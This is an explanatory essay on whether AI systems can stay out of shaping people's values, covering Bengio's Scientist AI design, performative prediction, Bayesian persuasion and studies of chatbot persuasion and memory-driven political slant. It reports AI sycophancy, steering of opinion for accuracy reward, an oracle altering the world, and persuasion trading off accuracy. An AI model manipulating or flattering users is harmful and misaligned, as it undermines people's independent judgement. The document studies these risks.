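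Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, explain the protection with the example of an AI that designs a transport network for a new city. People inspect the plan and like it. If the AI has learned what people approve of, the plan may look good partly because it suits the inspectors. If the AI knows only about transport, their approval is better evidence that the plan is good. They compare this to an exam, which is a fairer test of students who have studied the subject than of students who have practised on past papers. They also think that only a small design change separates a system that models people accurately from one that manipulates them, so a programming error could be enough to produce a manipulative system.

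Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that developers would give up some useful abilities by building systems that don't model people. The designer of a transport network has to know something about where people want to go and how far they will walk. Turning a vague request into a precise task usually means working out what the person meant, and it's hard to see how a machine could do that without a model of the person. Kumar and Garrabrant offer their arguments as a reason for more research into systems without such models, and say they are not decisive.

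The restriction suits Schneier's example of reading a medical test much better than his example of immigration. Whether migrants lower wages depends on how employers and workers behave, and whether they commit more crime depends on how migrants, police and neighbours behave. An AI that knew nothing about people could not answer either question. Most factual questions in political disputes concern people, so the restriction would keep AI from influencing public opinion largely by making it useless in those disputes.

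Even an AI that only predicts and has no goals could affect human values through its inventions. If a STEM AI found a cheap way to grow meat without animals, people who no longer relied on slaughter might judge it more harshly. AI would then have affected a moral question, though few would call this manipulation, and human scientists could cause the same change.

### Predicting agents without being one

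*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would know a great deal about people but have no aims of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, leads the research at LawZero, a non-profit organisation that works on safe AI. The paper sets out requirements and a mathematical argument, but the researchers have not yet built a system that meets the requirements.

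They trace the danger to the way developers make chatbots. A model that learns from human writing may pick up human drives from it, and post-training favours answers for their effect on raters. One result is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user.

The proposed alternative, Scientist AI, relies on the difference between predicting what an agent will do and being an agent. A detective can predict a fraudster's next move without committing fraud. Scientist AI's core, which the paper calls the Predictor, would likewise forecast people's plans, lies and threats without having a plan of its own.

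The researchers would first relabel most of the training text as records that a particular source made a statement at a particular time. They would label only direct measurements, computed results and proven statements as facts. The Predictor would then estimate whether each claim was true, treating its truth as one possible explanation of why somebody made it.

Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a statement deserves once an initial estimate has met all the evidence. Suppose eight websites state that the river's fish are safe, and all eight copied a press release from a factory upstream. A model that imitates text will probably repeat what most websites say. A system that aimed at the posterior would compare how likely the press release was in each case. If the factory would have issued it with probability 90% had the fish been safe, and 60% had they not been, someone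 who started with even odds should now believe the fish are safe with probability

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

Anyone who mistook the eight copies for eight independent reports would arrive at 96%.

The system would treat moral claims like other text. It would record that a certain person said "torture is wrong", which is a fact whether or not moral statements can be true. Bengio and colleagues say that they therefore don't have to settle that question, and they don't guarantee that the system would reach the moral truth if there is one. Storing moral claims this way comes close to putting into practice the idea that AI can be confined to factual work. The Predictor would learn who holds which values and why, and could forecast how many people will hold them next year, without adopting any of them.

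### Training that ignores consequences

The central safety requirement is that training must not reward or penalise a version of the Predictor for what happens after people receive its answers. Developers may not even choose between finished versions based on which did better in use. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of records, and if its answers later affect the world, those effects can be used only as ordinary data for training a successor. It may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers.

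The paper argues that training of this kind is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Serious harm, on the researchers' account, would take many wrong answers that all fitted the same scheme. Their main result is that, at any point in training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

They group the possible Predictors by how far their answers depart overall from the posterior. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training starts, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. They expect *R* to be tiny because a coordinated pattern of errors is rare, and *C* to be modest because nothing in training steers Predictors towards such a pattern.

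For example, they imagine a Predictor that screens the replies of a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 users, each over 100 critical exchanges, the Predictor would have to approve 10,000 replies that it should have blocked. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The researchers are right not to rely on this figure, because real errors share causes. A single misunderstanding of how users become dependent on a chatbot could lead a Predictor to wrongly approve thousands of replies. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody can calculate *C* or *R* directly in practice, so the result is only as strong as the informal reasons for thinking that both are small.

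The theorem's limited scope is the larger gap in the argument for the influence version of the confinement claim. The theorem limits the chance that the Predictor will cause harm by departing from the posterior in a coordinated way, but a forecast that matches the posterior exactly can still change what people value.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge him a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Their framework describes a predictive model by its internal settings, θ. *D*(θ) is the distribution of people and outcomes that results when decisions follow that model, and ℓ measures its error on each case, *Z*. A model with settings θₛ is performatively stable if

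θₛ minimises E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)] over all θ, with *Z* ~ *D*(θₛ).

Once a stable predictor is in use and people have reacted to it, no other model would have fitted the resulting data better. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) states that this data cannot refute the claim that the predictor is the best one.

Suppose the 1,000 adults in a town are debating whether landlords ought to accept refugees on the same terms as other tenants. Whatever their neighbours think, 400 of them accept this norm and 400 reject it. The other 200 side with the majority. The local newspaper asks an AI what share of residents will accept the norm next year and prints the answer, and everybody believes it.

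If the AI forecasts 60%, the 200 expect a majority for the norm and accept it, which brings the total to 600 people, or 60%. If it forecasts 40%, the 200 reject the norm and only 400 people, or 40%, accept it. Both forecasts are right and stable. Scoring the AI on each resident separately doesn't help, because the average squared error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in either case. Accuracy therefore gives the AI no basis for choosing between the forecasts, although the choice decides what most of the town will think landlords owe to refugees.

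The town has no majority until the newspaper prints the AI's forecast, so the 200 are not responding to a fact about their neighbours that the AI discovered. The voter in the earlier example was responding to a better forecast of wages, which would have been much the same whichever number she heard. The 200 may still hold the same deepest values, if they valued agreement with their neighbours all along. But their judgement about how landlords should behave has changed, and that is what the town was arguing about.

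In real towns, people distrust forecasts, see several of them and change their minds for other reasons, so most forecasts of opinion probably have small effects. Perdomo and colleagues prove that when outcomes respond only weakly to changes in a model, and the error measure is well behaved, repeated retraining settles on a stable point. Under similar conditions, all stable points lie close to one another and to the point of best achievable accuracy. The imagined town breaks the first condition, since raising the forecast from 50% to 51% changes 200 people's answers. If developers retrained the AI each year on the previous year's result, a first forecast of 55% would lead to 60% every year afterwards, while a first forecast of 45% would lead to 40%. In both cases, the forecasts from the second year on would match the results, so the data would seem to confirm them.

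How much a forecast can influence people also depends on who publishes it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reviews a measure called performative power, which is how far a platform can steer its participants through its predictions. One pollster among dozens presumably has little influence, but a chatbot that most of the town consults might have influence closer to that of the newspaper in the example.

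### When accuracy rewards steering

A system with no opinion about refugees can still have an incentive to steer people if its developers reward accuracy measured after the forecast has had its effect. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose a forecast of *q* makes the coin land heads with probability 0.6 + 0.2*q*. A forecast of 75% is stable, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. But the forecast with the lowest average squared error is about 83%, even though the coin then lands heads only about 77% of the time. The exaggerated forecast is further from the coin's actual probability, but it also makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the error overall.

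The same thing could happen in the town. Suppose that only 300 residents accepted the norm regardless and that 300 followed the majority. Forecasts of 60% and 30% would then both come true, but the average squared error per resident would be 0.24 for the 60% forecast and 0.21 for the 30% forecast. Training an AI to minimise that error would favour the 30% forecast, which leaves fewer people accepting the norm, because lopsided opinion is easier to predict. Bostrom describes a more extreme case, in which an oracle changes the world to make its questions easier.

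Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two mechanisms in performative prediction, learning and steering. The training that Bengio and colleagues propose for their Predictor would remove the reward for steering. It would not reward the Predictor for making opinion more lopsided, because no later outcome would count towards its training.

### Choosing between two honest forecasts

Scientist AI would still have to release one number to the newspaper. Bengio and colleagues give this job to ordinary program code around the Predictor, which they call the Scaffold. It should release a forecast *q* only if

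*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(release *q*)),

where *Q* is the Predictor's estimate that *y* will happen, given the background information *x* and the release of *q* itself. In practice, the Scaffold would try out candidate numbers, ask the Predictor what would follow from publishing each, and keep those that would come true. In the town it would find 40% and 60%. Some questions have no such number. If the 200 residents always opposed the majority, a forecast above 50% would produce 40% and any other forecast would produce 60%, so the Scaffold would have to settle for a forecast that came close.

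When several forecasts pass, the paper requires the Scaffold to choose between them by explicit rules that people can audit. It may, for example, pick the forecast with the lowest predicted chance of a harmful event. The designers define which events are harmful, and the researchers write of this definition, "Since this is a normative decision, it should be human-made". They add that they have not solved the problem of defining harm correctly.

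The newspaper will print 60% if the designers regard discrimination against refugees as the harm, and 40% if they regard pressure on landlords as the harm. The Scaffold could withhold the forecast, but the 200 would then go by rumour or what the loudest neighbours claimed, and the town would still reach some outcome. The paper assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious option and says that cases where silence carries risks need separate analysis.

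This is better than a system that picks one of the two forecasts for reasons nobody can inspect. It also means that people make the value judgement, as the authority version of the confinement claim requires. But unless somebody publishes the rule, those people are the designers, and the town's residents will know only that a very reliable system predicted 60%.

The Predictor's own neutrality has limits too. Under the researchers' formal test, roughly, swapping equally likely futures should not change the Predictor's answers. Their example is a counter that moves left or right along a line, where forecasts of its next step come true over a wide range. A Predictor that passed the test could not steer the counter towards a point ten steps to the right of the centre. It could still pull the counter back to the centre from both sides, because that behaviour stays the same when left and right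 are swapped. A similar effect on public opinion would pull it towards whatever the system's starting assumptions treated as the middle, which people on either side might not regard as neutral.

### Answers nobody reads

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed another way to remove the reward for steering, described in his 2017 paper with Xavier O'Rorke, *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. The system occasionally picks an answer at random and hides it before anyone sees it. The developers later compare the hidden answers with what happened and train the AI only on those, so the answers people read earn no reward. An unread answer cannot affect the outcome, so the AI can score well only by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

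In the town example, this leaves a single correct forecast, so the AI no longer has to choose between two that would each come true. Suppose that without any forecast, 80 of the 200 waverers would guess that most people accept the norm and would accept it themselves. The correct forecast is then 480 people in 1,000, or 48%.

The method has drawbacks, however. If the draw locks away one answer in 20, the developers have to ask 20 questions to get one answer the AI can learn from, and whoever needed the locked answer goes without it. The answers also predict only what will happen if nobody sees them. That is harmless for a question about a comet's orbit, but it makes them a poor guide for a health agency that wants to know how many people will fall ill after it publishes a warning.

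The method also fails to protect the residents' views. When the newspaper prints 48%, the 200 see that there is no majority for the norm and all of them reject it. Acceptance falls to 40%, which makes the printed number wrong. The AI forecast honestly and had no reason to manipulate anyone, yet 80 people who would have accepted the norm now reject it. Scientist AI would have anticipated the effect and offered 40% or 60%, but someone would have had to choose between them.

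### A predictor inside an agent

A predictor with no goals can also serve someone else's. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". If the Scaffold combined it with an agent, for instance, the whole system would pursue goals even though the Predictor had none. LawZero's public summary of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), says that the organisation is currently researching agentic extensions.

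A political campaign could use a simpler method. It could write 50 leaflets about refugees, ask the Predictor what share of readers would accept the norm after reading each one, and print the leaflet with the highest forecast. The Predictor would only give honest forecasts, but the campaign would supply the goal, and a few lines of code would turn the forecasts into a tool for persuasion. This could happen even if every leaflet contained only true statements.

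The researchers say the paper's safety argument does not cover deliberate misuse. Their guardrail, the check that withholds risky answers, could block the campaign's questions if the designers had listed political persuasion as a harm. But the same questions are useful to a charity that wants to explain refugee law clearly, so the designers would have to decide which kinds of persuasion to allow. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest giving the Predictor no knowledge of people, which would stop the campaign more reliably but would also keep the charity from getting useful answers.

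### Having no aim and having no effect

An AI that tries to change people's minds can test thousands of messages, keep the ones that work and adapt them to each reader. So can a system that learns a user's preferences and is free to shape them. Training that ignores consequences removes the pressure to search for persuasive messages. The system may still influence people, but that influence will not automatically become more effective as the system becomes more capable. If the design works as Bengio and colleagues hope, it would make AI much safer, and anyone worried about manipulation should prefer their Predictor to a chatbot that learns from its users' approval.

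But the influence version of the confinement claim is about how an AI affects people's judgement, whatever its aims. Lawmakers already separate effects from aims when they regulate opinion polls. Italy bans the publication of new polls in the last 15 days before an election, whether the pollster is honest or partisan. A goalless AI that answers questions about people resembles an honest pollster with far more readers and far more questions to answer. To find out how much it influences its readers, someone would have to compare them with people who did not read its answers, because inspecting its goals or training would not show this.

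## How can true statements steer a value judgement?

A speaker can influence a decision using only true statements by choosing which ones to share. For example, a campaign can test 50 leaflets that are all true and print the most effective one. Fact-checking protects people against lies, but it does little against this kind of selection. Economists have worked out how far such a speaker can move a decision, even when the listener reasons perfectly and knows what the speaker wants.

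### The prosecutor and the judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict whether or not the defendant is guilty. He and the judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent person as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full result.

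Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everybody, because each defendant is probably innocent. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict the 30 guilty defendants in every 100. But the prosecutor can do better with a less informative investigation. Suppose the culprit left blood at the scene, and the prosecutor orders a test of blood type. Every guilty defendant matches, and so do three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, the test clears 40, all of them innocent. The 60 who match are the 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows all this, so when she hears of a match she puts the probability of guilt at

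0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 50%,

and she convicts. The prosecutor has doubled his convictions by reporting only true test results. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) compares this to sorting defendants into two bins, with enough guilty people in the "convict" bin that the judge still convicts everyone in it.

He can't go any further, because if one more innocent defendant matched, those who matched would be more likely innocent than guilty, and the judge would acquit them all. Declaring every defendant guilty would not work either. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015) points out that a rational judge who knew about that policy would attach no meaning to the declaration.

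The method works because the prosecutor loses nothing when the judge's estimate falls. Evidence can't raise a rational person's estimate on average, so her estimates across all 100 defendants must still average 30%, which they do with 60 defendants at 50% and 40 at zero. But she would have acquitted those 40 without the test. The test also doesn't make her verdicts more accurate. If she acquitted everybody, she would be right 70 times in 100. With the test, she is right about the 40 she acquits and 30 of the 60 she convicts, which is also 70.

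The judge's values limit how many convictions the prosecutor can get. When she would otherwise acquit, the largest share of defendants he can get her to convict is the initial probability of guilt divided by the probability at which she convicts. If she thought a wrongful conviction was nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, she would convict only when guilt was at least 90% likely. With an initial probability of 30%, he could then get at most 0.3/0.9, or one third, of defendants convicted.

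The same calculation applies to the voter who valued the admission of more foreign workers at +4 if wages held up and −6 if they fell. She supports the proposal if the probability that wages hold up is at least 60%. Suppose she initially puts that probability at 45%. If a study settled the question, she would support the proposal 45% of the time. An employers' group that designed the study around her threshold could win her support 75% of the time (0.45/0.6). Her neighbour, who also starts at 45%, minds a fall in wages twice as much and needs a probability of 75%, so the group could win his support at most 60% of the time (0.45/0.75).

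Neither voter's payoffs change in this example. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, whereas Stevenson used the word for the emotional force of language. The model therefore shows that a speaker can affect how often a voter's values lead her to say yes without changing those values. It doesn't show that true statements change what people care about. This influence differs from a better forecast changing her mind, because someone with a stake in the verdict chose what she would learn.

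This kind of steering also depends on the choice being yes or no. In an example from Kamenica and Gentzkow, a lobbyist funds a study to influence a politician, who can set a policy anywhere on a scale and adjusts it in proportion to what she learns. The lobbyist never gains by making the study only partly informative. He does best with full disclosure if his aims are close enough to the politician's, and with no study if they are too far apart. Yet industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. One explanation Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest is that the intended audience isn't fully rational.

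### Rival sources and unknown methods

The prosecutor's success depends on several assumptions. The judge knows how the investigation works, reasons perfectly and has no other source of information.

*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) adds a defence attorney who wants an acquittal and can also order any investigation at no cost. He can't suppress the blood test, but he has every reason to order a DNA test for the 60 defendants who matched, because it would clear 30 of them. The only stable outcome is that the judge learns the truth and convicts 30%. If the defence attorney were the only source of evidence, he would gather none and the judge would acquit everybody.

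Competition helps less when the rivals want to hide the same thing. In another version of the trial, the defendant is a confessed terrorist, and the question is whether the CIA tortured him to get the confession. Both attorneys also want to stop terrorist groups from learning about the CIA's methods. If they care enough about this, the trial can end without the truth coming out, and beyond a certain point neither attorney wants to reveal anything.

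Some laboratory evidence supports both halves of this theory. Wu and Ye, in *Competition in Persuasion*, found that people who were a listener's only source used a noisy signal, as the model predicts, and that listeners followed their suggestions. Two competing sources revealed more in total. A chatbot user can also ask a second chatbot or read a newspaper, but unlike the defence attorney, that second source may have no reason to look for what the first one left out.

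A judge who doesn't know the prosecutor's method may be much worse off. If she wrongly believes that his investigations always reveal the truth, he can order a test that every defendant fails, and she will convict all 100. If she suspects the trick, she will ignore the test and acquit everybody, including the guilty. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication would serve the prosecutor better than the one in their model, but their proof assumes a judge who isn't mistaken about his method.

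Some uncertainty about the prosecutor's method can help the judge, however. *Frequentist Persuasion* (2025) studies a listener who learns how reliable a speaker is from a limited number of past cases. In the courtroom example, a judge who is slightly uncertain about the prosecutor's method is better off than one who knows it exactly, because he reveals more to her.

Chatbot users can't easily learn this way, because later events rarely show whether a summary of the immigration debate was balanced. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) cites Rafael Batista, who studies AI's effects on society, as saying that AI companies don't disclose how they train their commercial models or choose their sources. Users also may not know what a chatbot has recorded about them. *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN,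 describes a study of chat archives from 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had created 96% of its stored memories without the user asking, though OpenAI has since changed how ChatGPT's memory works.

### Facts, order, comparison and wording

Every speaker has to decide how to present what is already known. In a hypothetical country with 10 million workers, the government proposes to raise the number of work permits it issues to foreigners from 20,000 a year to 30,000. After the last such increase, builders' pay fell by 2% and took three years to recover, while the average wait for a place in a care home fell from nine months to five. In this example, the increase in permits caused both changes, so every sentence in the table is true.

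| Choice | Likely to win support | Likely to lose support |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The last increase cut the wait for a care-home place from nine months to five. | The last increase cut builders' pay by 2%. |
| Order | Builders' pay recovered within three years, after falling by 2%. | Builders' pay fell by 2%, and took three years to recover. |
| Comparison | Each year, the plan would admit one extra worker for every 1,000 already employed. | The plan would raise the number of permits by half. |
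| Wording | Employers could hire 10,000 more people from abroad each year. | Employers could import 10,000 more foreign workers each year. |

Choosing which facts to mention can change someone's verdict without changing any forecast. When the voter thought there was a 50% chance that wages would hold up, she valued the proposal at −1 and opposed it. Suppose she then learns about the care homes and values shorter waits at +3, whatever happens to wages. The proposal is then worth +2 to her, so she supports it. She may always have cared about old people, but she hadn't thought of them when she considered work permits. Her deepest values haven't changed, but whoever mentioned the care homes influenced which of them affected her decision.

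The two sentences about builders' pay give the same information in a different order, so a perfectly rational reader would draw the same conclusion from both. But order affects people who stop reading early or remember the opening best. The model of the prosecutor leaves out such effects because it assumes the judge is perfectly rational.

Both comparisons in the table are correct, and neither is the obvious choice. An extra 10,000 permits is a large increase for a small programme but a small addition to the workforce. A reader who knew both totals could work out one figure from the other, but someone who hears only that permits will rise by half may imagine a much larger change. Reporting both figures would help, but it would still leave out other possible comparisons, such as with permit numbers in a neighbouring country or 20 years ago.

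Wording can influence a reader who already knows all the facts. The same 10,000 work permits can be described as letting employers "import workers" or "hire people from abroad". "Import" suggests that the workers are goods, while "hire" suggests an ordinary employment decision. The choice of verb may change how a reader feels about the workers without changing any forecast about wages.

A speaker with an aim can search for the combination of facts, order, comparisons and words most likely to achieve it. Researchers already give AI this kind of task. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) puts language models in the role of prosecutor and instructs them to choose and frame evidence to make a conviction as likely as possible.

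A speaker with no aim doesn't conduct that search but still has to choose which facts about the permit plan to include, what order to put them in, what context to give the numbers and which words to use. The effects of these choices may partly cancel out, or they may favour one judgement overall because of the available material or the speaker's habits.

NPR reports that Adam Johnson, a voter in West Virginia, asked ChatGPT to compare two Senate candidates on immigration. It listed several of Senator Shelley Moore Capito's positions, including support for stronger border enforcement, but noted that her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, had published less detail. An answer based on public records will generally contain more about an incumbent than about a challenger. This could help or hurt Capito, depending on what the voter thinks of her record, and either result can happen without anyone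 intending it.

Different models may also look for different facts. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes a study that required two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterm elections. OpenAI's model more often searched for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, focused more on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. OpenAI's model chose Democrats in 97% of its answers, and Grok chose Republicans in 92%. The search topics may have led to those choices, or both may have reflected the same leaning. The researchers used developer versions of the models, and the consumer apps initially declined to answer the same question.

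Checking each statement would not reveal this kind of slant. In WAMC's *UMass researcher, colleagues tackle AI-produced election misinformation in new study* (2026), the researcher Heesoo Jang describes a chatbot as a speaker without an intention. She argues that accuracy is too narrow a test, because a factually correct answer can still confuse readers by omitting important context. Chatbots also make factual errors. Her team found that nearly 10% of 107 answers ChatGPT gave on one day shortly before the 2024 US election were inaccurate. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports a test of seven chatbots in which 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% contained a clear error or a misleading claim.

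### An audit of election answers

A chatbot can also choose different facts for different people. *Wiemy, jak AI reagowała na wybory w USA*, an article in the Polish weekly Polityka, describes a study in which researchers asked 12 language models more than 12,000 questions during the 2024 US campaign. When the researchers added a line such as "I am a Democrat", the models kept to the facts but changed which ones they used. Asked about American health care, Claude 3.5 Sonnet emphasised wider access and affordability for a Democrat, and market solutions and lower costs for a Republican.

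In that study, researchers told the models what the supposed user believed. A team at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) tested whether something similar happens with real people's own accounts. CITP Blog (2026) reports that the team recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, just before the midterm elections, a browser extension sent political questions through the participants' accounts. It asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory on, which let the system draw on earlier conversations, and twice with memory off.

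The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice. In one, the user named the cost of living as their main concern and asked whom to support in the Texas Senate race. Participants told the researchers about their politics beforehand, but the researchers didn't pass this on to ChatGPT. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side). Each model was given all four answers to a question together, in random order, with no indication of which had used memory.

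ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the researchers first measured how much the slant varied between answers with the same memory setting. Answers with and without memory differed by 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings are spread) more than this baseline, or roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. This extra difference was largest for local election news, at 0.24 standard deviations.

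With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The shift was 0.11 for Democrats and 0.08 for Republicans, though the Republican shift could have been chance. Compared with the answer given without memory, the personalised answer was at least one point closer to the user's party 19% of the time and at least one point further away 14% of the time. Democrats' answers moved most on voting advice, by 0.24 standard deviations, and Republicans' moved most on local news, by 0.31.

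Very little of this was open advice. The AI judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to voting-advice questions. The websites that ChatGPT cited leaned no further left or right with memory on, and a separate program found no change in how positively ChatGPT described each candidate. The researchers conclude by elimination that the slant seems to come from emphasis, and one measurement that needed no AI judge gives this some support. For Democratic users, turning memory on reduced the share of answers that named the Republican candidate first from 56% to 48%. There was no clear change for Republican users.

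Using AI judges is a weakness, but it matters less here than it would in a study of whether ChatGPT leans left or right overall. If a judge rates everything slightly too far to the left, the error affects all four answers and largely cancels out when the researchers compare them. But the judges may detect differences that human readers would miss, or overlook some that readers would notice. The CITP researchers also call their results preliminary and say the numbers may change.

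Some users may want this shift. Someone who has often asked ChatGPT about childcare may want an answer that says more about it, and Johnson deliberately told ChatGPT his political principles so that it would use them. But the voting-advice questions in the audit already stated what the user cared about most. Any further adjustment came from information that was not in the question and that the user might not have known the system was using.

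The personalised answers moved towards the side the user already favoured, so they are more likely to strengthen a view than to reverse it. The prosecutor, by contrast, gains only by changing the verdict of a judge who would otherwise acquit. Batista similarly warns that chatbots that select information to suit the user can leave people more confident "without necessarily learning more about the world". If that happened on a large scale, Democrats and Republicans could ask the same question and come away further apart, even if every statement they read was true.

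The team repeated the experiment with 167 users about a week after the election, changing the questions to the past tense where that made sense. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports a shift towards the user's party of 0.08 standard deviations, which was not statistically clear. But ChatGPT named a candidate more often than before, in 34 of 616 voting-advice answers. Memory made no difference, as 17 of those answers came with it on and 17 with it off. When one user asked about corporate corruption in Texas, ChatGPT named the Democrat James Talarico as the closest match, then gave a table of only his positions. The researchers can't tell whether the end of the election or the past tense caused the change.

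Neither experiment tested whether the slant changed anyone's views. The researchers compared answers, and had no control group of users who received only unpersonalised ones. A slant of a tenth of a point might have no effect on a reader, or it might add up over hundreds of conversations. Other experiments have measured changes in opinion directly, but with chatbots that researchers had instructed to persuade. AFP's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes experiments in which such chatbots were far less persuasive when researchers told them not to use facts.

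## How much do conversations with AI change political opinions?

Researchers measure a chatbot's influence by randomly assigning people to a political conversation with it or to a control group, and comparing their opinions afterwards. Participants usually rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. If the people who talked to the chatbot average 58 and the control group averages 50, the conversation shifted opinion by 8 percentage points (pp). The average doesn't show whether everybody moved a little or a few people changed sides.

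### Facts work better than moral appeals

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular position. They also gave the model one of eight strategies, chosen at random. The basic one was "Be as persuasive as you can". Others came from theories of persuasion. For example, moral reframing means presenting a policy in terms of values the listener already holds, and deep canvassing means drawing out the listener's own experiences.

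The basic instruction shifted opinion by an average of 8.34 percentage points. Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.60 points, more than any other strategy, while moral reframing and deep canvassing shifted opinion less than the basic instruction did. Personalisation, which meant giving the model information about the user or training it on such information, added 0.43 points on average and always less than 1 point.

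These experiments weaken the claim that AI can be confined to factual work. Making the chatbots stick to the facts would have left them their most effective strategy for changing political opinions. Such a rule could have limited their influence if they had persuaded people mainly through moral appeals.

The researchers also counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to supply information, and fewer than 10 when told to use other strategies. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with a further shift in opinion of about 0.3 percentage points.

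About 81% of all claims were accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. In one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the model was told to supply information, compared with 78% under a different instruction. The researchers also trained a reward model to predict which reply would change the user's mind most, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn. This made openly available models 2.32 percentage points more persuasive and reduced their share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points.

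This doesn't mean that false claims persuade better than true ones. When the researchers told one model to make up its information, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre España also stresses that the researchers don't claim inaccurate information is more persuasive, only that inaccuracy and persuasiveness tended to rise together. A model pushed to produce many supporting facts may run out of accurate ones.

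A developer can also change how persuasive a chatbot is through ordinary post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which they believe were the same size and differed only in post-training. The later version was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 points lower. They estimate that training a model with 100 times the computing power would increase persuasiveness by about 3.2 points, slightly less than the difference between the two versions.

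*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 participants, in which reading AI-written messages changed attitudes on policies as divisive as an assault weapons ban. Conversation seems to be more persuasive than reading alone. In the 2025 British experiments, talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from the same model. However, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two American studies in which neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

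### AI against champion debaters

A shift of 10 pp is hard to interpret without knowing what a skilled person could achieve in the same conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The strongest group was 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the political issues themselves, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The participants they tried to persuade did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

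The table shows how much each group's opinions on those issues changed, compared with a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

| Persuaders | Shift in opinion (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

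Participants who began by opposing the position were also more likely to end up supporting it if they talked to an AI (48%) than if they talked to any of the groups of people (24% to 34%).

The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had shifted opinion, and check what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, the debaters wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but they were only 1 percentage point more persuasive, which could have been chance. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 percentage points.

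The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly their message length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters had written 54 words and taken about a minute and a half. With these limits, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, and these ratings dropped almost twice as much as their ratings of how well the AI understood them.

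Both people and AI systems were more persuasive when they made more factual claims. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of factual claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinion shifted. The number of accurate claims accounted for less, 75%, which suggests that claims persuaded people whether or not they were true. Participants were also poor at detecting falsehoods, as whether they thought a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

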